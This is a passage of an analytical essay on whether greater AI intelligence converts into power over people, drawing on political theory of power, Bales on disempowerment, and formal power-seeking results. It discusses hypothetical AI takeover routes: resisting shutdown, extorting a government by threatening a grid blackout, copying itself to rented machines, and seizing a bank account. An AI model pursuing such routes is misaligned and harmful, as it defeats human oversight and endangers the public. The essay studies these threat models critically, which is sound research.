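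The forum post also makes a claim about the world. Players of the team game Dota 2 are rated from 0 to about 14,000, with an average of 2,000 to 2,500. By the post's rough figures, each extra 1,500 points for one player triples the team's odds of winning. A top-rated player in an otherwise even game of 2,000-rated players therefore gives the team odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. By this reasoning, an AI would win if it made slightly but consistently better decisions than any combination of humans against it. This is reasonable for contests that resemble the game, but in Dota 2 two teams of five play under the same rules, and the better player is there from the start.

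### Stalin, Trevithick and the copies

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a problem he ran into with the success definition. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of "domains" (fields). The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are competent and clever, but says that when people imagine a superintelligence, they don't picture a more extreme version of Trump.

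The example is a stronger objection to Patel's wording than to Legg and Hutter's formula. Stalin could get a steelworks built, a novel banned or a rival shot because of the office he held. The formula compares agents in the same environments, so Stalin would have to start where everyone else does. His score would partly reflect his ability to win such an office, which was no doubt considerable, but not the power the office gave him.

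If we instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, Patel says, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He suspects that this skill may correlate with extreme power even more weakly than height does. He thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go mislead us because their designers isolated and rewarded one kind of strategic reasoning. Real power, he argues, comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, which Patel thinks has no strong connection with that kind of power.

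One reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question is fair, because a weak correlation among politicians, generals and professors, most of whom are fairly clever, is little evidence about the effect of a much larger gap in intelligence. There are also far more brilliant people than presidencies, so most brilliant people would lack great power even if brilliance helped a lot.

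Patel thinks that intelligence matters a great deal for groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with national success. (Some of the national correlation may come from wealth raising IQ, since richer countries tend to have better schools and healthier children.) Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain acquire a global empire. In Baldwin's terms, the inventors' intelligence was a power resource for Britain, though Trevithick had little power over anyone. An AI system that invented a great deal might similarly make its owner or its country powerful. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink them.

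In a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argues that power among humans goes to whoever is best placed to direct other people, because someone must bring together people's different abilities before a group can pursue complicated goals. In the reader's view, a developer could run thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI system, which would not need a leader like Stalin to make them cooperate. The reader also imagines a system with a great physicist's understanding of nature and Trump's intuition about people.

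This answers Patel's point about collaboration among the copies, but it doesn't show that people would collaborate with them. The reader expects such systems to gain more and more control over the physical world, provided that someone creates them and they get the opportunity. That proviso is a *conversion assumption*, a premise about what must hold for a capability to become power over particular targets. Such premises often go unstated, but the reader states this one.

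How well the copies would work together is separate from how able each one is. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) sets out an economic model with a variable for each. An AI is "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every kind of productive work. It is "supercooperative" if average output in a firm staffed only by AI grows without limit as the firm grows. An AI could be supercompetent without being supercooperative, in which case adding copies would not keep raising average output indefinitely. It could also be supercooperative without coordinating better than the best humans do, because the definition does not compare AI with humans. The model concerns production and wages, so it is more relevant to Patel's automated firms than to whether copies of an AI could govern anyone.

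### Definitions that leave success out

Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. In a footnote, he excludes broader notions such as achieving objectives. He accepts that this makes intelligence a bundle of different abilities, because houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

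With this definition, the connection between intelligence and power needs an argument, and Carlsmith makes it cautiously. He offers Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of what human minds can achieve, but says people built them using the culture and technology they inherited. He considers the argument from our dominance over chimpanzees suggestive but far from conclusive, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice yet never controlled the fate of mice.

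He also grants that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies, and that a full account would have to include more about them. He answers that AI systems could also form groups and use technology, and that a company without humans would escape some of the limits that human abilities and values place on our companies. This prediction about organisations is plausible, but better planning and memory alone don't guarantee it.

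In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that supercapabilities do not entail "superpowers". A superpower in Bostrom's sense requires a system to exceed what the rest of civilisation can do at the time, so a system with abilities far beyond the human level could still lack one. Drexler concludes that "mere superintelligence" would not confer superpowers in a prepared world. On hacking, he notes that some practical operating systems already had mathematical proofs of their security in 2019.

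He means demanding preparation, in which people would use AI of the same level to rehearse attacks and defences in physical simulations biased in favour of the attackers. They would then install defences with an ample safety margin before they needed them, and monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they couldn't trust.

Drexler expects AI capacity to be so widely spread that any one system will exist among peers whose combined abilities exceed its own. But he allows that fast progress based on private tools could open wide gaps between competing groups. A system far ahead of its rivals might then have superpowers, while a system with the same abilities would have none in the prepared world. Under his distinction, we therefore can't infer power from ability alone, but the distinction gives no reason to expect one of these worlds over the other.

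Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), and propose breaking intelligence down into capability and power. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment, and they think power is what matters for the effects of AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For instance, institutions can be very slow to change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become obvious.

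Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that biology fixes what humans can do. In their view, people's abilities come from their mastery of tools, including AI, so progress in AI can make people more capable as well as machines. This is part of why they doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that evolution on the African savannah was unlikely to have brought human forecasting to the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant humans without tools.

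Their comparison holds only if the tools serve the people using them. In a takeover, the best available AI may be the adversary, leaving people with whatever weaker systems they can still trust. The outside limits also constrain a system that needs permission more than one that acts without it. An air traffic authority can refuse for decades to buy new equipment, but that won't stop anyone from breaking into the old equipment.

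### Skill in using what one has

Suppose intelligence is skill in turning other resources into results. Political scientists have long disagreed about how far a lack of such skill explains why a strong country fails to get its way. Baldwin thought the country had the wrong resources for the task, like a player with a good bridge hand in a poker game. Others blamed failed conversion, in which a country has the resources it needs but doesn't use them well.

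Klaus Knorr's *The Power of Nations* (1975) takes the conversion view. Knorr distinguished putative power, a stock of means a nation can accumulate, from the actual power that results when conversion succeeds. He considered the target's perceptions and values only at the conversion stage. Baldwin objected that analysts should consider them earlier, because if a target's values make him impossible to influence, no one has even putative power over him.

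Baldwin thinks the conversion explanation lets analysts excuse their mistakes and directs attention to the party trying to exert influence, when the answer may lie with the target. He prefers to count skill as one more resource.

People arguing about superintelligence can make the opposite mistake. Analysts of Vietnam could explain away a failure by citing a lack of skill, whereas someone who says that a superintelligence would find a way, whatever it lacked, explains away a missing resource by citing great skill. In both cases, skill is used to explain any gap between the resources and the outcome, so no inventory of the resources could count against the claim.

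A superintelligence's power would depend heavily on how its skill combines with its other assets. In Cline's formula, a country's strategy and will multiply its other assets. Cline scored Soviet strategy at 0.8 and American strategy at only 0.3, which helped put the Soviet Union ahead. If intelligence is a multiplier of this kind, a superintelligence commanding a large army would get far more out of it than a human general could, but one with no assets would have no power. If skill instead adds to other assets, a sufficiently skilled system could start from nothing. An AI system always has some assets, since it has some computing time and usually somebody who reads its output. Stories in which a system starts on one computer and ends up ruling the world depend on how much it can do with those few assets.

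The reader who answered Patel argues that Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology, combined with control over human labour, would let him do with it. If so, a superintelligence could do more with a president's authority than a president could. This leaves open how it would get that authority.

### Is intelligence like money?

If skill counts as a resource, we can ask how fungible it is. Money is the standard example of a fungible resource, and Baldwin explains that it is special because it is both a common measure of economic value and a medium of exchange. The owner of an oilfield can easily exchange it for a factory, but a state will have trouble converting the means to deter an atomic attack into leadership of the Third World. Because the same money can buy medicine, buy food and pay taxes, more of it is almost always better, and people can save it for disasters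 they can't foresee.

A political resource that helps with one goal can hinder another. In Baldwin's examples, preparing to dominate the world militarily may make it harder to win people's hearts and minds, and a nation that stores food for a seven-year famine may find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food aid. He suggested ranking resources by how likely they are to be effective "in most situations with regard to most people over the most scopes". Information ranks high by this test and hula hoops rank low, but he added that no political resource is anywhere near as widely useful as money.

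As a resource, intelligence should rank at least as high as information, since it helps its owner gather information and act on it. It can also earn money. A system that writes good software can sell it and spend the proceeds on anything for sale, including human labour. But if many equally able rivals offer the same work, the system may earn little from abilities that would have made it rich ten years earlier. Some of what a takeover requires, such as the loyalty of an army, is also hard to buy at any price.

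Intelligence can even be a handicap, because people who learn that a system is very good at persuasion may stop listening to it. Drexler thinks it would be difficult for an AI system to take control of the world, openly or by stealth, without provoking powerful actors to move against it first.

Political scientists have had a similar argument about military force. Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that force is useful on many issues that aren't military. It can have spillover effects, as when American protection of Western Europe and Japan during the Cold War made it easier for them to open their economies to one another. A state can also link issues, for example by making its military protection depend on trade concessions. Baldwin disagreed with Art in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art (1999) replied in the same issue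 of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

Cases of linkage are good evidence that force can affect economic policy, but they don't show that force is about as fungible as money. For that, force would have to work on most issues and most targets, and it would also matter whether some other means would have achieved the same result more easily. A resource that helps a great deal on one issue and a little on twenty others is only moderately fungible by Baldwin's test.

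Linkage is probably the most useful part of Art's argument for thinking about AI, because it describes how a system with one outstanding skill might extend its scope. For example, a system that had hacked into a country's electricity grid could use its access to influence legislation, by threatening to switch off the grid unless the government changed a law. The threat would work only if officials believed it and feared a blackout more than they disliked the change, and if the system kept its access while the grid's engineers tried to shut it out.

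Intelligence doesn't necessarily become more fungible as it increases. A rich person can buy more than a poor one, but their money is equally fungible. Similarly, a system that became a thousand times better at mathematics could solve far more mathematical problems and still be no better at winning a mayoral election. To show that intelligence is fungible, one needs evidence that gains in one field bring gains in others, and that those gains extend to the people who matter there.

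### Who has to prove what

Baldwin proposed that when such evidence is missing, analysts should start by assuming that power resources are specific to a situation, and change the assumption as they find evidence that the resources are fungible. He contrasted this with the approach of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who were also sceptical about fungible power but left it to the sceptics to find exceptions. By Baldwin's rule, someone who has shown that an AI system excels at programming still needs a separate reason to expect that it could govern a province.

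Baldwin had practical reasons for the rule. The strategist Thomas Schelling had demonstrated that slight changes in context can turn an asset into a liability. The United States had failed to achieve its goals in Southeast Asia, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had affected US foreign policy despite all the country's weapons. Baldwin also thought his colleagues tended to exaggerate fungibility and rarely exaggerated the importance of context. He offered the rule only as the most useful working assumption "during the next decade". All his evidence is about states, so the rule may not apply to intelligence at all.

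The main reason for an exception is that intelligence can find or make the resource that a situation requires. A plane loaded with nuclear weapons can't serve as a rescue helicopter, but a good planner can see that a rescue needs a helicopter and look for one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) mostly questions the value of general intelligence, but describes it as a "meta-capability", meaning one that makes other capabilities easier to acquire. It credits this capability with the medicine, agriculture and industry that keep eight billion people alive. Baldwin's remark that oil and uranium became power resources only once people had a use for them also supports the exception, because finding those uses took intelligence.

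These examples give less support to the claim that a single system could do the same quickly. Medicine and industry came from generations of cumulative work, and uranium was no use without mines, factories and a government prepared to pay for them. Drexler complains that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the ability to learn with competence, although a system can have one without the other. A system able to learn anything would still need data, equipment and time to do the learning, and its opponents could try to deny it all three.

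The strength of the case for an exception depends on what the system lacks. If it needs a piece of knowledge, such as an undiscovered flaw in a program it can already inspect, thinking may be enough to supply it. It would have to buy computers and labour in competition with other buyers, or steal them despite whoever guards them. Public office and consent are harder still to get, because other people have to grant them and can refuse someone far more intelligent than they are. Baldwin's presumption is therefore weak for tasks that consist mostly of finding things out, but it remains reasonable for a claim to power over everyone in every respect.

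Deciding who bears the burden of proof in a factual debate doesn't necessarily settle what anyone should build. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to show that a system can't acquire the means for a takeover, even if nobody has shown that it can, because nobody could undo a takeover. Baldwin was wary of reasoning from the worst case, since states that prepare for an unlikely catastrophe may neglect a smaller but more likely one. Which danger deserves more attention depends on how probable and how bad each is, and a rule about the burden of proof doesn't provide those estimates.

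Evidence for the exception would have to come from systems that obtain missing resources on their own. Researchers could give the same system tasks in very different fields, each time leaving out something essential, such as a password, a tool, money or somebody's cooperation. People who know what the system is after would try to stop it from getting the missing item. If more intelligent models did better on all of these tasks with the same starting access, budget and computing time, that would be good evidence that intelligence is fungible. The evidence would be better still if the models had no training on similar tasks.

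Baldwin's presumption would gain support if success depended mostly on what the researchers had provided. For example, successive models might get much better at breaking into computers but no better at getting officials to hand over authority, or they might do well when they start with an employee's login and fail without it. The presumption would also gain support if defenders with equally good AI cancelled out each improvement in the attackers, since greater intelligence would then bring power only over people who hadn't prepared.

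High scores in many fields are weaker evidence of fungibility than they appear, because whoever sets a test normally supplies what each task requires. A mathematics problem comes with its premises, and a programming task comes with a working computer. A model that passes both tests has demonstrated two skills, but its ability to obtain a computer remains untested.

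## Power to achieve goals and power over people

Baldwin and Dahl wrote about *power-over*, the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. In most arguments about AI risk, power means *power-to*, the capacity to bring about a range of outcomes. A castaway alone on an island gains power-to by learning to fish, build and grow crops, but has nobody to have power over.

Carlsmith uses "power" for the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives "in a given environment", which usually includes money and computers. This definition makes it easy to explain why an AI system might seek power. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark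 that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running.

Only part of Baldwin's demand applies to power-to. Nagel's point that a claim about power must name an effect still holds, because "able to achieve things" is incomplete without saying which things. But the effect need not be a change in anyone's behaviour, so a claim about power-to needs a scope and may have no domain. It also needs a setting, as Carlsmith's phrase "in a given environment" implies, because a resource that is useful in one setting may be useless in another, as a suitcase of cash would be to the castaway.

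An argument that AI will take over has to show how power to achieve goals becomes power over people, and Carlsmith makes this a separate step. One of his premises is that some AI systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. The next is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and he assigns this premise its own probability. Someone who hears only that AI systems will seek power can easily overlook the second premise.

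### When an AI's gain is a human loss

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, examines this step. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and that their goals will include no respect for human flourishing. He then asks whether people would lose power as a result. A quick argument that they would goes as follows:

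1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, plausibly including humans, will lose power.

If "power" means illegitimate power over others, the first step is true, since somebody has to be subject to it. The step is false for power to achieve goals, because a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more while the patients can do more too. The second step depends on instrumental convergence, which is about power to achieve goals. Bales concludes that the argument is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses.

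To repair it, he first distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Not all power-over is illegitimate. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but they consent to this and benefit from it.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
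- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could suffer one of these without the others. Suppose humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity would have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy, but nobody would give people orders or take their food. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as "disempowerment".

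An AI system with a lot of power-to might seek power over people in order to use their labour and to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. How much people would lose depends largely on the system's goals. Bales uses the term *broadly scoped*, taken from Ngo and his co-authors, for goals that apply over long periods and on a large scale. (This has nothing to do with Baldwin's "scope".) The goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, is broadly scoped, while the goal of advising within the next minute on a single share purchase is narrow.

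A system with narrow goals might employ people, and it might protect itself by keeping them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. It would have little reason to control civilisation. A system with broadly scoped goals could always benefit from more human work, and might treat even slight interference as a threat worth suppressing. It would also have a use for civilisation's resources in its own project. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have goals this broad.

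The argument also requires an intermediate range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people, and a sufficiently strong one has little reason to, because it does every job better than they do and has nothing to fear from them. If capabilities grow fairly continuously, some systems should pass through the zone. But perhaps any system strong enough to control humanity would already be too strong to need to, or would control people for a while and then lose interest.

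The zone may be wider than this suggests, because people can be dangerous to a system far more capable than they are. People who built one superintelligence can probably build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. So what people do with their computers could still matter to a system long after their labour has stopped being useful to it.

Even within the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries sometimes go to war for what others produce, but they often trade for it, since war harms even the winner. People attacked by an AI system would probably retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, and might find allies among rival systems. Bales concludes that an AI system might do better by trading with people than by trying to subdue them. He notes, however, that research on countries suggests trade makes war less likely between two partners, but that having many partners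 can make war more likely, because each country depends less on any one of them. He also notes that critics of the International Monetary Fund and of China's Belt and Road programme argue that economic ties can themselves be a way to wield power.

The comparison with countries is most convincing when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Trade is attractive partly because conquest is risky, and a large enough lead would reduce that risk. A system with such a lead might also want little that people could offer, which would weaken the case for trading with them and the case for controlling them at about the same point.

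An AI system could also disempower people without controlling what anyone does. Some ways of acquiring resources, such as inventing a better method of mining, leave everyone better off, but others, such as theft or buying up scarce land, leave less for everyone else. A system with extremely broad goals might take so much that people could no longer live decently, or at all. This argument doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because people may own something the system can use even if their labour is worthless to it and their anger can't harm it. Yudkowsky made an extreme version of the point when he observed that human bodies are made of atoms, which an AI could use for something else.

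Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if one assumes, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky do, AI systems that are radically more capable than people and pursue power without limit. But he considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. He leaves aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together disempower people without any of them intending to.

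### A formula for power-to

When Carlsmith defines power, he refers readers who want a more formal definition to a paper by Alexander Turner and his co-authors. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model the world as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. They define the power an agent has in a given state as

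POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where

- s is the state in which the agent starts.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for a goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.
- V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect, starting from s, if it always makes the best choices for R.
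- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a hypothetical case, an agent must move in one step to one of k outcomes, whichever it chooses, and then stay there forever. The discount rate is 0.9, and the reward for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

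1. An outcome with reward r pays r at every step after the first. The discounted total is 0.9r + 0.81r + 0.729r + …, which comes to 9r.
2. The best choice is the outcome with the highest reward, so V*(s, γ) − R(s) is 9 times the highest of the k rewards.
3. The factor (1 − γ)/γ is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which cancels the 9. The same cancellation happens at any other discount rate.
4. POWER is therefore the average value of the highest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1).

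An agent with one possible outcome has a POWER of 1/2, an agent with two has 2/3, and an agent with three has 3/4. An agent that people are about to shut down whatever it does, for example, has only one possible outcome but still scores 1/2, because any outcome satisfies a randomly chosen goal halfway on average. POWER therefore includes what Barry called luck, whereas Dahl's measure subtracts it.

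Suppose one agent can reach only shutdown, and another can reach any of three other outcomes. With random rewards, the first agent has a POWER of 1/2 and the second has 3/4. But if the only goal that matters gives a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, the first agent has a POWER of 1 and the second has 0, although neither the agents nor their options have changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals in this way.

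They respond by counting goals. Moving the reward of the goal that rewards only shutdown to each of the other three outcomes in turn gives three more goals. Of these four goals, three favour the agent with more options. Their theorem generalises this to any distribution of goals. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, perhaps with the outcomes relabelled, then at least as many of the rearranged distributions favour the state with more options as favour the other. They also prove that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most goals, with "most" counted in the same way. They conclude that optimal agents would often tend to avoid shutdown, because a system that has been shut down has no options left.

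A state with more POWER isn't always the better one to go to. In one of their examples, an agent can go north to a state with three possible outcomes or north-east to a state with two of the same three. POWER is 3/4 in the north and 2/3 in the north-east. But with random rewards, going north-east is better two times out of three, because going north is a detour unless the extra outcome is the best.

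Using the formula requires specifying much the same things as making a claim about power-over. The distribution of goals sets the scope, which is what the power is a power to do. The discount rate γ partly sets the time frame, because an agent with a low γ gets little from outcomes that take many steps to reach. The environment includes any opposition. Suppose an AI system on a company's server can stay there, copy itself to a rented machine, or take over the company's bank account. If these are the only outcomes, its POWER under random rewards is 3/4. If the company hires guards who block the copying and the theft, its POWER falls to 1/2, although its intelligence hasn't changed.

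The formula has no term for domain. People appear in it only as part of the environment, in the probabilities that one state follows another. A system that rules a country could have high POWER, and so could one that works alone in a well-equipped laboratory.

V* also assumes that the agent knows the best thing to do. As Turner and colleagues point out, you could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. So they offer a second version of the measure, based on the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and five possible final outcomes, two of which it can reach only by finding one particular action. If its rewards are random as before, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Better knowledge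 raises its power, but only up to a limit set by the environment. This helps separate what a superintelligence would gain by thinking from what it would gain by being in a better position.

### What the theorems predict about AI

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

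The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap is wide. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. The second, stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe requires a third, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. As an example, Thorstad says he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

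He makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems in an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorems mainly concern shutdown. They may help explain why a system bent on disempowering humanity would resist being switched off, but not why it would be bent on that, since an agent could seek POWER to save the whales.

Another objection, a thought experiment called Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that an agent would enter it under most goals. Either this is an easy solution to the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike and would not care how many there were. In the second case, counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either. I think this is the most damaging objection,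 because it shows that the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the rearranged goals may have nothing to do with how an agent came to have its own. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone can swap the values he places on these two outcomes, but that doesn't show he could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes greatly increases the number of wicked rearrangements without making him any more likely to be wicked. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. An AI system's chance of ending up with a bad goal depends on its training, which their model leaves out.

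Thorstad also expects systems that understand morality to be less likely to misread their instructions disastrously. He reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means and a reason to cause such harm.

Thorstad adds that the theorem's notion of power matches none of the three that Bales distinguishes. That is true of the power the AI gains, but anyone it incapacitates loses power-to. One could calculate POWER for the people in the environment and see whether it falls as the AI's rises. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with a related measure of how much influence a player has over what happens next. In two-player games, agents that minimised this measure for the human behaved as adversaries, while agents that maximised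 it were helpful.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of *lotteries*, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But real options are rarely related in either of these ways, because most open some possibilities and close others.

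Tarsney proves that no formula can fill all the gaps when there are three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, for example, the agent can choose between two kinds of control. *Veto* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. *Boost* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| | Expected utility with veto | Expected utility with boost |
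|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please choose the veto and those that are hard to please choose the boost, so we can't say which an agent is more likely to choose without some information about its goals. Tarsney concludes that no ranking of every situation by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. This supports Baldwin's demand even for power-to, because "more powerful, whatever its goals" is a meaningful comparison in only some cases.

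Whether an agent will seek power is easier to predict when the power within its reach is close to absolute. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, nothing could be better, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most of them will find it tempting unless pursuing it has serious downsides or their prospects are already excellent. If they are instead among many competing powers, the theory predicts much less. The result therefore helps to predict what a superintelligence would do if it had such a chance, but can't help to show that it would have one.

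Tarsney also points out that one person's power, in his sense, doesn't always come at the expense of another's. If friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, then each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. If they wanted different toppings and were ready to insist, one of them would have the power to get olives only if the others couldn't stop it. Whether an AI system's power comes at the expense of ours likewise depends on its goals, our goals, and whether either side will give way.

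### At whose expense

Suppose an AI system diverts a river to cool its data centres, and the farms downstream dry up. The system has not got the farmers to do anything. They may move away, but the system does not need them to, and they would be no better off if they stayed and starved. Killing people fits Baldwin's framework even less well. Even if we stretched his broad notion of "behaviour" to include dying, the answer to "what did it get them to do?" would be the same for every killing and would not explain how the killer managed it.

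Baldwin's category of costs comes closer, because it covers harm to a target that never gives in. But in his examples, such as the sanctions on Rhodesia, the harm is part of an attempt to influence someone. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales quotes, described a kind of power that requires no such attempt. People who plant trees or poison forests change the conditions in which others live, sometimes for generations. Theorists of structural power make a related point about people who shape the choices open to others.

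For catastrophes of this kind, the question "over whom?" should become "at whose expense?" The answer must specify who loses what, compared with what they would otherwise have had. Dahl's subtraction still works if it is applied to the farmers' losses instead of their behaviour. The questions about means, starting position, opposition and timing also apply.

The claim that a system could rule people needs different evidence from the claim that it could destroy them. To rule people, a system must communicate with them, know what they want or fear, and make promises or threats that they believe. Destroying them requires materials, energy, physical access and enough time before anyone stops it. What people want affects whether threats work on them, but not whether poison does. Baldwin observed, for example, that threats work badly on masochists.

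## Whether a general claim about power can be justified

People who think a superintelligence would be as far above humanity as an adult is above a toddler may find Baldwin's demand for scope and domain pedantic, since nobody asks "at what?" when told that an adult is more powerful than a toddler. They can argue that the details stop mattering if the advantage is large enough. Whether this argument is good depends on what the unqualified claim that a superintelligence would be powerful means, and it could mean at least four things.

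### Four readings of "more powerful than humanity"

- *Success at everything*: the AI gets whatever it wants, from anyone, on any issue. A single failure would refute this, and some failures are certain in advance. No player can force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent, and two superintelligences that want opposite things can't both succeed.
- *Better on every issue*: the AI does better than people at hacking, persuasion, fighting and everything else that might decide a conflict. One issue on which people do better would refute this.
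- *Better on average*: people may be ahead on some issues, but the AI is ahead once we weigh them all up. Nobody can refute this without knowing the weights.
- *One decisive issue*: there is at least one issue on which the AI would win and on which winning is enough to defeat humanity. To refute this, a critic would have to go through every issue and show either that the AI would lose or that a win wouldn't be enough.

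Few people who say without qualification that a superintelligence would be powerful can mean that it would succeed at everything. The claim would be justified if the superintelligence were ahead of the other party on every issue, because it would then be ahead on average, however the issues were weighted. This is why we can say that an adult is more powerful than a toddler without specifying an issue. The adult is taller, stronger, richer, better informed and more persuasive.

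But "better" has to include the resources each side has. A superintelligence might be a better strategist than any general but have no soldiers, and then the general would have the advantage on any issue that soldiers decide. Similarly, as long as only humans can vote in a parliament, an AI can't outvote them, although it may influence how they vote.

The claim about a decisive issue is the hardest to refute, because a critic can't list every issue and the one that matters may be one nobody has thought of. It is also hard to support without naming the issue, and a supporter who names one has mostly stated the scope.

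### Cline's index and the choice of weights

Ray Cline tried to measure national power with a single overall score. Baldwin complained that Cline had built a purpose into the index and told readers about it too late. Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for international aggrandisement, and low marks to those without. Towards the end of his book, he described the strategy he wanted the United States to follow and admitted that it had been implicit in the preceding pages. A country that only wanted to be left alone would score badly on this index even if nobody could make it do anything.

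Cline also gave points for territory and population. The Sprouts thought such figures "acquire political relevance only when viewed in some frame of assumptions" about who is attempting what against whom. A large territory may help a country survive an invasion, but it can also be expensive to police.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose someone scores an AI system and a government from 0 to 1 on three issues.

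| | Networks | Persuasion | Physical force | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Government | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, the government is more powerful. If networks have weight w, and persuasion and force share the rest equally, the AI scores 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) and the government scores 0.4w + 0.75(1 − w), so the AI scores higher when w is above about 0.47. Two people who accept every score in the table will therefore disagree about which is more powerful if one gives networks half the weight and the other gives them 40 per cent.

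The weights must depend on what the parties are trying to do. Networks deserve almost all the weight if the aim is to steal a design from a company's computers, while physical force deserves most of it if the aim is to hold a capital city against an army. Choosing the weights is therefore a way of stating the scope, and a claim that omits them still needs a scope but doesn't show what it is.

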